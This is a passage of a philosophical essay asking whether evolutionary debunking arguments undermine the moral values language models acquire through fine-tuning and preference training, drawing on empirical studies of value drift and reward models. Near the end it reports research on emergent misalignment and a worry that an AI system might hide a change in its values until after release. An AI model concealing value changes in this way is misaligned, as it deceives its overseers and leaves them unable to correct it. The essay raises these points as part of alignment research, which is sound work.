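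A defender of the model could object that training is the model's origin rather than part of its development. An untrained network with random parameters has no values, so perhaps the model that condemns cruelty only comes into existence through training. Different training would then have produced a different model, just as different parents would have had a different child. The objection is more plausible for the initial training on text than for later training on ratings, which starts with a model that can already answer moral questions. Even if all training were part of the model's origin, it would still have given the model its values. Inheritance is also part of a person's origin, and the negative view counts it as an explanation of the person's traits.

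The role of accident is also easier to examine in training than in evolution. Mogensen's doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, argues that evolution can debunk moral beliefs after all, because our moral outlook reflects arbitrary contingencies of our ancestry. He compares this outlook to the whale's horizontal tail. Most fish beat their tails from side to side, but whales beat theirs up and down because they descend from land mammals whose spines bent that way. A model's values might similarly reflect which raters a company happened to hire. Developers could test this by training copies of the same model with different groups of raters, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution.

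### Whether the defence returns if training is selection

If SGD is a form of selection, the negative view may protect trained values after all, depending on what the variants are. The table compares several ways to produce a model that condemns cruelty and shows, for each, what would have happened to the same network if its developers had wanted the opposite.

| How developers get the model | What gives this network its values | Same network under the opposite standard |
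|---|---|---|
| SGD on ratings | Changes to its parameters | Would praise cruelty |
| Competition between parts of one network during training | Some parts growing at the expense of others | Would praise cruelty |
| Guess and check | The random draw of its parameters | Would condemn cruelty, and developers would discard it |
| Choice among finished models | Its earlier training | Would condemn cruelty, and developers would reject it |

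The defence applies again only to guess and check and to the choice among finished models, where a filter acts on networks that already have their values. Most of the reasons for calling SGD selection concern variants inside a single network, such as circuits or subnetworks. If one circuit grows as a competing one shrinks, the circuits may be subject to selection, but the network persists and changes its behaviour. Similarly, selection among a woman's immune cells helps explain why she is now resistant to measles, although nobody selected her from a group of women. Witteveen's treatment of Lewens's case suggests that he would classify this as development that involves selection, and so accept it as an explanation of her resistance.

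One could also treat the network after each step as the offspring of the one before. The final network would then inherit most of its values from its parent and get the rest from the latest gradient step. There would still be no filter, since each network has exactly one offspring. The gradient would take the place of mutation, and the negative view allows that mutations help to explain an individual's traits.

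Treating the variants as the possible functions, whose probabilities training changes, doesn't introduce a different individual either. The same network could have ended up with another function, so explaining why one function became more probable than another explains what this network came to compute.

Even where the negative view applies, it gives little reassurance. If developers drew networks at random and kept one that condemned cruelty, its values would come from the draw rather than the filter, but the draw would be no more sensitive to moral truth than the filter. If they instead chose among models trained by SGD, the training would still explain the chosen model's values, and the debunker could examine that. The defence would help only if the remaining source of the model's moral beliefs were more trustworthy than selection.

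### How the finished model forms a judgement

Mogensen's objection about proximate causes needs adjustment before it applies to a network. Levy and Levy count development as proximate, and training is development, so a debunker who points to training isn't confusing an ultimate cause with a proximate one. But training is over by the time the model answers a question. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, recommends dropping the word "ultimate" because it mixes two distinctions, between immediate and historical causes and between mechanism and adaptive function. For a trained model, the relevant distinction is between the historical causes of its parameters and the computation that turns a question into a judgement.

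Part of Mogensen's point still holds. Two models could give the same answers to every moral question in their training, one by recognising phrases that raters disliked and the other by working out who would suffer. Their values would come from the same ratings and update rule, so an argument based only on those would apply equally to both models, even though they would judge an unfamiliar case differently. Similarly, a person taught to check proofs by a teacher who cared only about exam results can still be good at recognising valid ones.

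Levy and Levy's reply also applies to networks, where the evidence can be better. Debunkers of human morality have to reconstruct the conditions in which our ancestors lived, then assume that we inherited their ways of forming beliefs. Developers can keep the training data and ratings, and they are studying the same network that was trained. For the game-playing agent and its coin, a record of the training levels would show whether the agent could have succeeded in all of them by always going right. Similarly, moral training data that included kind acts described in harsh words and cruel acts described in polite ones would count against the idea that a model that did well in training judges by tone.

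Researchers can also examine the mechanism directly, as Singh and colleagues did by swapping labels. One could swap the tone of two descriptions while keeping the acts the same. If the model's verdicts followed the tone, that would undermine its moral judgements, however they arose. If the verdicts followed the acts, there would be one less reason to distrust them, but the model could still be mistaken about which acts are wrong.

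Levy and Levy's point about flexibility is harder to apply. A language model often changes its answer when a user gives it an argument, so its training doesn't make its judgements permanent. This flexibility could make its moral views more trustworthy if it responds to good arguments, or less trustworthy if it gives way to anyone who insists. To find out which, researchers could give it good and bad arguments with equal insistence and compare how often each kind changes its answer.

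## Whether the kind of process changes the verdict on trained moral values

The debunker's main charge against trained values is that training had nothing to do with moral truth. Whether this charge succeeds may not depend on what kind of process training is. Suppose Sober's two schools, the one that filters applicants and the one that teaches everyone, use the same answer key. Both end up with pupils who hold true beliefs if the key is right and false ones if it is wrong. On this view, all that matters is whether the cause of a belief, be it selection or teaching, is truth-sensitive, meaning that it would have tended to produce a different belief if the truth had been different.

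### Whether Street's argument needs evolution

Klenk (2017), in *Old Wine in New Bottles*, argues that Street's case against moral realism does not depend on evolution. Street herself accepts any causal explanation of our values, "whether Darwinian or otherwise". Klenk then argues that even a general claim about causes is not enough to refute realism. The realists he has in mind think that moral facts exist independently of our minds and cause nothing, so they never expected moral knowledge to come from the causes of our beliefs. They appeal instead to sources such as rational intuition. A woman's upbringing may have caused her to believe that stealing is wrong, but she may also be able to see for herself that it is.

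To rule this out, the debunker needs a different argument, which Klenk takes from the philosophy of mathematics. Paul Benacerraf and Hartry Field asked how our beliefs about numbers could match the facts if numbers have no effect on anything. If nobody could explain the match even in principle, we would have reason to doubt the beliefs. The same challenge applies to moral facts that cause nothing. If this argument succeeds, the debunker no longer needs to appeal to evolution, because the challenge applies to moral beliefs however they arose.

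If Klenk is right, the dispute over SGD has no bearing on the global challenge to moral knowledge. It is hard to explain how training could make a model's beliefs match moral facts that cause nothing, but no harder than explaining how the raters' own beliefs could match them, and the use of gradient steps doesn't add to the difficulty.

History might still discredit particular beliefs. Klenk thinks that even here the argument depends mostly on a moral claim. We regard the evolved tendency behind xenophobia as distorting only because we already think that killing outsiders is wrong. This seems too strong for trained models. If a software fault had replaced all the ratings about animal experiments with coin tosses, developers would have reason to distrust the model's views on the subject before deciding which views were correct. Klenk could reply that the model might have learned about animals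 elsewhere. He imagines a man called Bob who became a vegetarian because the cover of a book on animal ethics moved him, which looks like a bad reason until we learn that Bob also studied the book. But developers can investigate whether a model has a second source, for instance by training a copy without the faulty ratings.

### What counts as evidence of error

The SGD update rule contains no term for moral truth. Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, would call it an off-track influence, meaning one that promotes something other than truth. She points out that off-track influences can be reliable. Evolution selected for survival, but it still made animals good at judging cliff edges. Similarly, the update rule contains no term for arithmetical truth, yet a network trained on correct sums can learn to add. An off-track influence is bad only if what it promotes diverges from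 the truth. The debunker of trained values therefore has to show that what raters approve differs from what is right.

Vavova argues against debunkers that nobody can establish such a gap without assuming something about morality. If we may assume that pain is bad, we can test other beliefs against that assumption and correct some of our errors. Without any moral assumptions, we cannot tell whether the beliefs evolution favoured are the true ones. She compares this to guessing whether two sealed boxes hold the same kind of thing when we know nothing about the contents of either.

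One might object that someone who knows nothing about a subject can still recognize an unreliable method, such as drawing one of 45 names from a hat to identify the 19th president of the United States. Vavova answers that this person does know something relevant, namely that the right name is no more likely to be drawn than any other. A debunker would have to show that evolution is similarly unconnected to morality, and she thinks this again requires moral assumptions.

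For AI systems, Vavova's argument supports specific doubts more than general ones. If raters reward flattering answers, developers have evidence of error because they already believe that flattery is a poor substitute for honesty, and they can use the same belief to decide what to correct. But Vavova claims only that debunkers have not shown our moral beliefs to be mistaken. She thinks people may keep their beliefs until they get evidence of error. Developers deciding how much power to give a new system should probably ask for more, such as positive evidence that its judgements are reliable.

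### How approval becomes a value

After a language model has learned from a large amount of text, developers usually continue with supervised fine-tuning. They provide examples of good answers, and SGD raises the probability that the model will give them. Preference training often follows. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers can use these choices to train a reward model, a network that scores answers. If it gives the chosen answer a higher score by d, it treats the probability of that choice as

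1 / (1 + exp(−d))

so a difference of 2 corresponds to about 88%. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more common, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

Developers can also write a set of principles and have another model use them to compare answers. The developers then approve answers indirectly, through the judging model's interpretation of their principles. A principle such as "respect human dignity" leaves much open to interpretation.

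Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, traced when models with 3 to 8 billion parameters acquired their values. They repeatedly asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and used another language model to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning one model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and that probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of computer-generated tasks and answers, instead raised its probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

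The models learned most of their values from WildChat or Alpaca, although people mainly use those datasets to teach instruction-following. Later training on two standard preference datasets hardly changed these values. The chosen and rejected answers in the preference datasets differed mostly in style, so they contained little information about which values to hold.

### The same ratings with different processes

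Suppose a moral claim has a 0.5 probability of being true. Raters favour it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, and otherwise they favour its denial. Training then gives the model the raters' view with probability 0.99 and the opposite view with probability 0.01.

If the claim is true, the model can come to hold it in two ways. Either the raters favour it and training succeeds, with probability 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792, or the raters oppose it and training fails, with probability 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. The total is 0.794. If the claim is false, the same calculation gives 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.206. Someone who learns that the model holds the claim should therefore raise its probability to

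0.794 / (0.794 + 0.206) = 0.794

The table compares this with a less faithful process and with raters who favour the claim equally often whether or not it is true.

| Raters favour the claim | Training follows raters 99% of the time | Training follows raters 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time if true, 20% if false | 0.794 | 0.77 |
| 80% of the time either way | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The calculation is the same whether SGD is the 99% process and a filter such as guess and check is the 95% one, or the other way round. In this example, the quality of the ratings matters far more than the choice of process, and no process can make insensitive ratings informative by following them more closely.

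Evolution affects the calculation through the raters. If Street is right about what follows from realism, natural selection gave humans many of their moral tendencies whether or not the resulting beliefs were true. That would put the raters in the bottom row, and a model that learns from them would inherit the problem even if SGD is nothing like natural selection.

### What the example assumes

Real methods can follow raters much less closely than 95% of the time. Bhatia and colleagues tested this with artificial preference data in which the chosen answer always supported a position and the rejected one opposed it. On immigration, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.53 with DPO and by 0.15 with the related method SimPO, but did not rise with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. They attribute PPO's result to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a smaller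 penalty allowed larger changes. All three methods use gradient steps, so whether a method selects among networks or alters one can't explain why their results differ.

If training followed the raters only 60% of the time, the figure in the top row would fall to 0.56. The method can therefore matter a great deal, but only because it affects how much of the raters' information reaches the model.

The example also assumes that training is equally likely to fail whether the raters are right or wrong. If training instead reproduces the raters' verdicts 99% of the time when they are right, but only 60% of the time when they are wrong, the probability that the model is right rises to 0.872, which makes it more reliable than its raters. This could happen if the raters' correct verdicts form a pattern while their mistakes are scattered, because a network may learn the pattern before it memorises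 the exceptions. If the mistakes also form a simple pattern, the network could learn that just as easily.

Combining many raters can have a similar effect. If five raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. A process that amplifies the majority view therefore increases accuracy when raters are usually right and reduces it when they are usually wrong.

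Some training methods amplify majorities. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. They trained models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, from all of one to all of the other. On questions covered by the training data, the models tended to favor the more common answer more often than it appeared in the data. Supervised fine-tuning and training sequences ending in DPO amplified the majority most, while sequences ending in reinforcement learning with GRPO amplified it least. When the models reasoned before answering, their views roughly matched the proportions in the data. Because the groups differed in political and religious opinion rather than making independent mistakes about a known truth, amplification could not be expected to make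 the models more accurate.

The example's last major assumption is that the model's only evidence about the claim comes from the raters. A model trained on a great deal of moral argument might have other evidence, just as Bob had from reading the book. Researchers would also have to estimate the figures of 0.8 and 0.2. They could test raters on cases whose answers the researchers consider settled, but this requires the kind of moral assumption that Vavova describes.

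### Questions that no rater judged

The calculation applies only to claims that raters judged. A model will also be asked moral questions that nobody considered during its training, and its answers to those have to come from something other than the raters' verdicts.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give a formula for the result that reward training approximates:

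new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

where ∝ means "proportional to" and a larger β allows the model to move further from its starting point. Two answers that earn the same reward keep their old ratio, as they would under pure selection. The earlier training on text then decides between them, although developers may think of the finished model's values as coming from their raters.

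Reward models can inherit preferences from the language models they are built on. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When scoring answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models, those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those based on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. The original language models showed the same difference.

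They then trained their own reward models with identical settings and data. More data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. A large difference remained after more than 630,000 comparisons in another pair of reward models, which used a method that preserves more of the original language model. Raters can thus overrule an inherited preference if they supply enough relevant judgements, but developers can't assume that raters have supplied enough.

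Liu and colleagues found that training also moved models towards the more common group's views on survey questions absent from the training data, though by less than on the questions it included. Smaller models trained on these models' outputs picked up their preferences, even when the material contained no explicit questions of opinion. A value can therefore spread through training data that no rater would recognise as moral.

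This kind of spread can be harmful, as in emergent misalignment, where a model trained on bad behaviour in one narrow area starts to behave badly in others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to test whether a different path through training would avoid this. They found no strong run that behaved better in general while fitting the narrow data equally well. The model's internal activity before the narrow training did help predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. In this case the starting model seems to have mattered more than the path, though other changes to the path might have worked.

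*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples had seemed to undo the models' misalignment almost at once. With the lengths evened out, further training could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. What a model carries over to a new case may depend on features of the examples that have nothing to do with morality.

The process can therefore matter more for unjudged questions than for judged ones. One method might extend the raters' correct verdicts properly in 70% of new cases, and another in 55%. If errors in both directions were equally common, learning that a model holds a claim would raise the claim's probability from 0.5 to 0.7 under the first method and to 0.55 under the second. Differences of that size are plausible, since SGD and guess-and-check generalised very differently from a handful of images. But they depend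 on which of the functions that fit the training data each method tends to reach, and knowing only whether a method is selection doesn't tell us whether those functions give better moral answers.

A preference for simplicity doesn't settle this either. Suppose raters condemn cruelty to dogs, cows and children but never consider octopuses. A simple rule against causing pain would extend their verdicts well, at least if octopuses feel pain and pain matters whoever feels it. But suppose they also approve of keeping promises in a hundred ordinary cases. A simple rule that promises are always binding would wrongly require someone to keep a promise to help with a murder. A bias towards simplicity is truth-sensitive only where the moral truth is simple in the network's sense, which may differ from a philosopher's.

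### Values that a rerun would have changed

Mogensen argued that our moral outlook is suspect because it reflects accidents of our ancestry. Training also involves accidents, such as the choice of random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) explains that the seed can affect a fine-tuned model through the order of the training batches and the starting values of some parameters. Researchers rarely compare several seeds, because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

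*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports one of the few comparisons. The researchers trained five versions of each model on each dataset, changing only the seed, and measured how harmful their responses were. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. The test measured behaviour, not moral belief, and the range also included randomness in the model's choice of words. Still, the result suggests that testing only one run may mislead a developer about what the training recipe usually produces.

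Such variation weakens the evidence that a model's belief provides. In the earlier calculation, the 95% process produces a model that disagrees with the raters in one run out of 20, which is why the figure is 0.77 instead of 0.8. If half of all runs produced such a model, the figure would be 0.5 and the model's belief would provide no evidence. But agreement between runs doesn't prove that a belief is true, because a hundred models that learned from the same biased ratings could all share the same false belief.

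The choice of data can be as accidental as the choice of seed. Bhatia and colleagues classified 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat as neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca as supportive. A company that chose between them on price or convenience would also be choosing some of its model's political views, probably without noticing.

Earlier stages of training can also leave effects that later ratings don't remove. Liu and colleagues gave 11 copies of a model different political leanings, from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought all of them back to equal agreement with both sides. DPO on an even mixture left them close to the leanings they had been given. With DPO, strongly one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach equal agreement.

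Even models with similar final leanings differed in stability. After two stages of training, models that had leaned Republican throughout changed 2% of their answers under an intervention called "override". Models that were neutral after the first stage and leaned Republican after the second changed 10%. A developer who tested only the final answers would miss this difference.

Contingency doesn't distinguish selection from other processes, since guess and check could also produce different values on each run. Whether the same network could have turned out otherwise matters to the negative view. But someone deciding whether to believe the model's answers needs to know how often the process would have led to a different answer for reasons unrelated to the truth.

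### Scores and reasons

Gradients might seem to give SGD another advantage over selection, because a gradient can reflect the content of a judgement, while a filter uses only whether a candidate passed or failed. Suppose an expert writes that a doctor shouldn't lie to a patient about an operation because the patient has a right to refuse it. In supervised fine-tuning, each word of this answer affects the gradient, including the words that give the reason. A model that learned the reason might also apply it to a researcher who hides the risks of an experiment. If a rater only marked the verdict as a pass, that mark wouldn't show whether the rater cared about lying, operations or consent.

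But the reason is in the expert's answer, not in the gradient itself. A filter could use the same answer by keeping only networks that give its exact wording a high probability. This would take an impossible number of candidates, so in practice the gradient makes detailed teaching feasible. SGD also often works with scores alone. In reinforcement learning, the model receives one score for a whole answer, even if the rater had excellent reasons for that score.

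This form of training selects among the model's answers, and here selection does make a difference, because training can reward only answers that the model gives. If a model never suggests telling the patient the truth, raters can't approve of the suggestion, whereas a written example can teach it directly. Selection needs variation, as the Price equation implies, and a model with settled views produces very little. Liu and colleagues explain some of their results similarly. GRPO learns from differences in reward among several answers to the same question, so it has little to learn from when nearly all the answers agree. For some one-sided models, training sequences that included GRPO couldn't restore equal agreement, whatever mixture of opinions was used.

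The effect concerns which judgements a process can teach, and doesn't make those judgements more or less sensitive to the truth. A model that is hard to change will keep bad values as well as good ones. An expert with a persuasive but mistaken theory would do more damage by explaining it than by giving a single mistaken verdict, because the model could apply the theory to many new cases.

### Debunking arguments and alignment

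Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine what debunking means for alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on appropriate values. If evolution has left all our values hopelessly mistaken, we can't say what the appropriate values are. Telling a system to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, wouldn't help, because the decision to do so is itself a value judgement. Arguments that debunk only some of our values would change which values developers aim for. For example, if our belief that humans matter more than other animals came from a bias towards our own group, developers might have to stop teaching it to AI systems.

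They also worry that an AI system could itself encounter a debunking argument and change its values in response, even if the argument were unsound. Hiding such arguments would probably fail, since a capable system could find or reconstruct them, and might take the secrecy as a sign that they were good. Teaching the system to respond to them carries a different risk. It might hide a change of values until after its release, as a child in a strict religious home may hide her doubts until she leaves. The system would also know that people had shaped its values, often in ways that don't track the truth.

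According to Dale and Saad, human ratings are a poor remedy on their own because most people have no training in judging such arguments. Feedback from other AI systems works best when a problem divides into small parts, but questions about debunking are hard to divide because they involve ethics, science and the theory of knowledge at once. Dale and Saad think it is safer for a system to revise its values too little than too much, provided that humans can still correct it. For example, the system could ask for human approval before any high-stakes action. They also tentatively propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only with a high level of agreement.

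None of this depends on whether SGD is selection. A system that learned SGD wasn't selection would still know that its values came from people who are products of evolution. The fixed-signal example suggests that a debunking argument can give a system a reason for uncertainty, but no reason to adopt any particular new value. When the ratings in that example are uninformative, the probability of the claim stays at 0.5, which is also the probability of its denial.

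### If there is no independent moral truth

Antirealists can reject the idea of a moral truth that training might miss. If what is right depends on our attitudes, learning morality from raters could be like learning etiquette from the people whose etiquette it is. Dale and Saad note that nobody tries to debunk etiquette, because different attitudes would have made different manners correct.

How much this helps depends on whose attitudes count. On the crudest version, a moral claim is true if these particular raters approve of it. The raters are then always right, so only training can introduce error. In the calculation, if a model holds the claim, the claim's probability rises to 0.99 or 0.95, depending on how faithfully training follows the raters. Few antirealists accept this version, because it implies that cruelty would be right if the raters praised it.

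On more plausible versions, moral truth depends on what people would accept after careful reflection with full information, which a hurried rater can get wrong. If raters agree with the reflective verdict 80% of the time, the earlier figures of 0.794 and 0.77 still apply, but "true" now means matching that verdict. On such a view, facts about evolution could even count against a moral belief. Dale and Saad give the example of someone who thinks wasting food is always wrong but would give up this belief after learning how it evolved. They add that antirealism is itself a belief about morality, so the antirealist has to ask whether evolution distorted that belief too.

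Vavova reaches a similar result without assuming realism. Her version of the debunking argument needs only the premise that morality is about more than what helps us reproduce, which most antirealists accept. The corresponding premise about training is that morality is about more than what raters approve.

An antirealist could also say that the model's own attitudes determine what is right for it. Training could then hardly give the model false moral beliefs, since different training would have changed the moral truths for it along with its values. This would protect the model from debunking, but it wouldn't reassure anyone else. If a model had learned to praise cruelty, it would be right by its own standards, but its developers would still have strong reasons not to release it.
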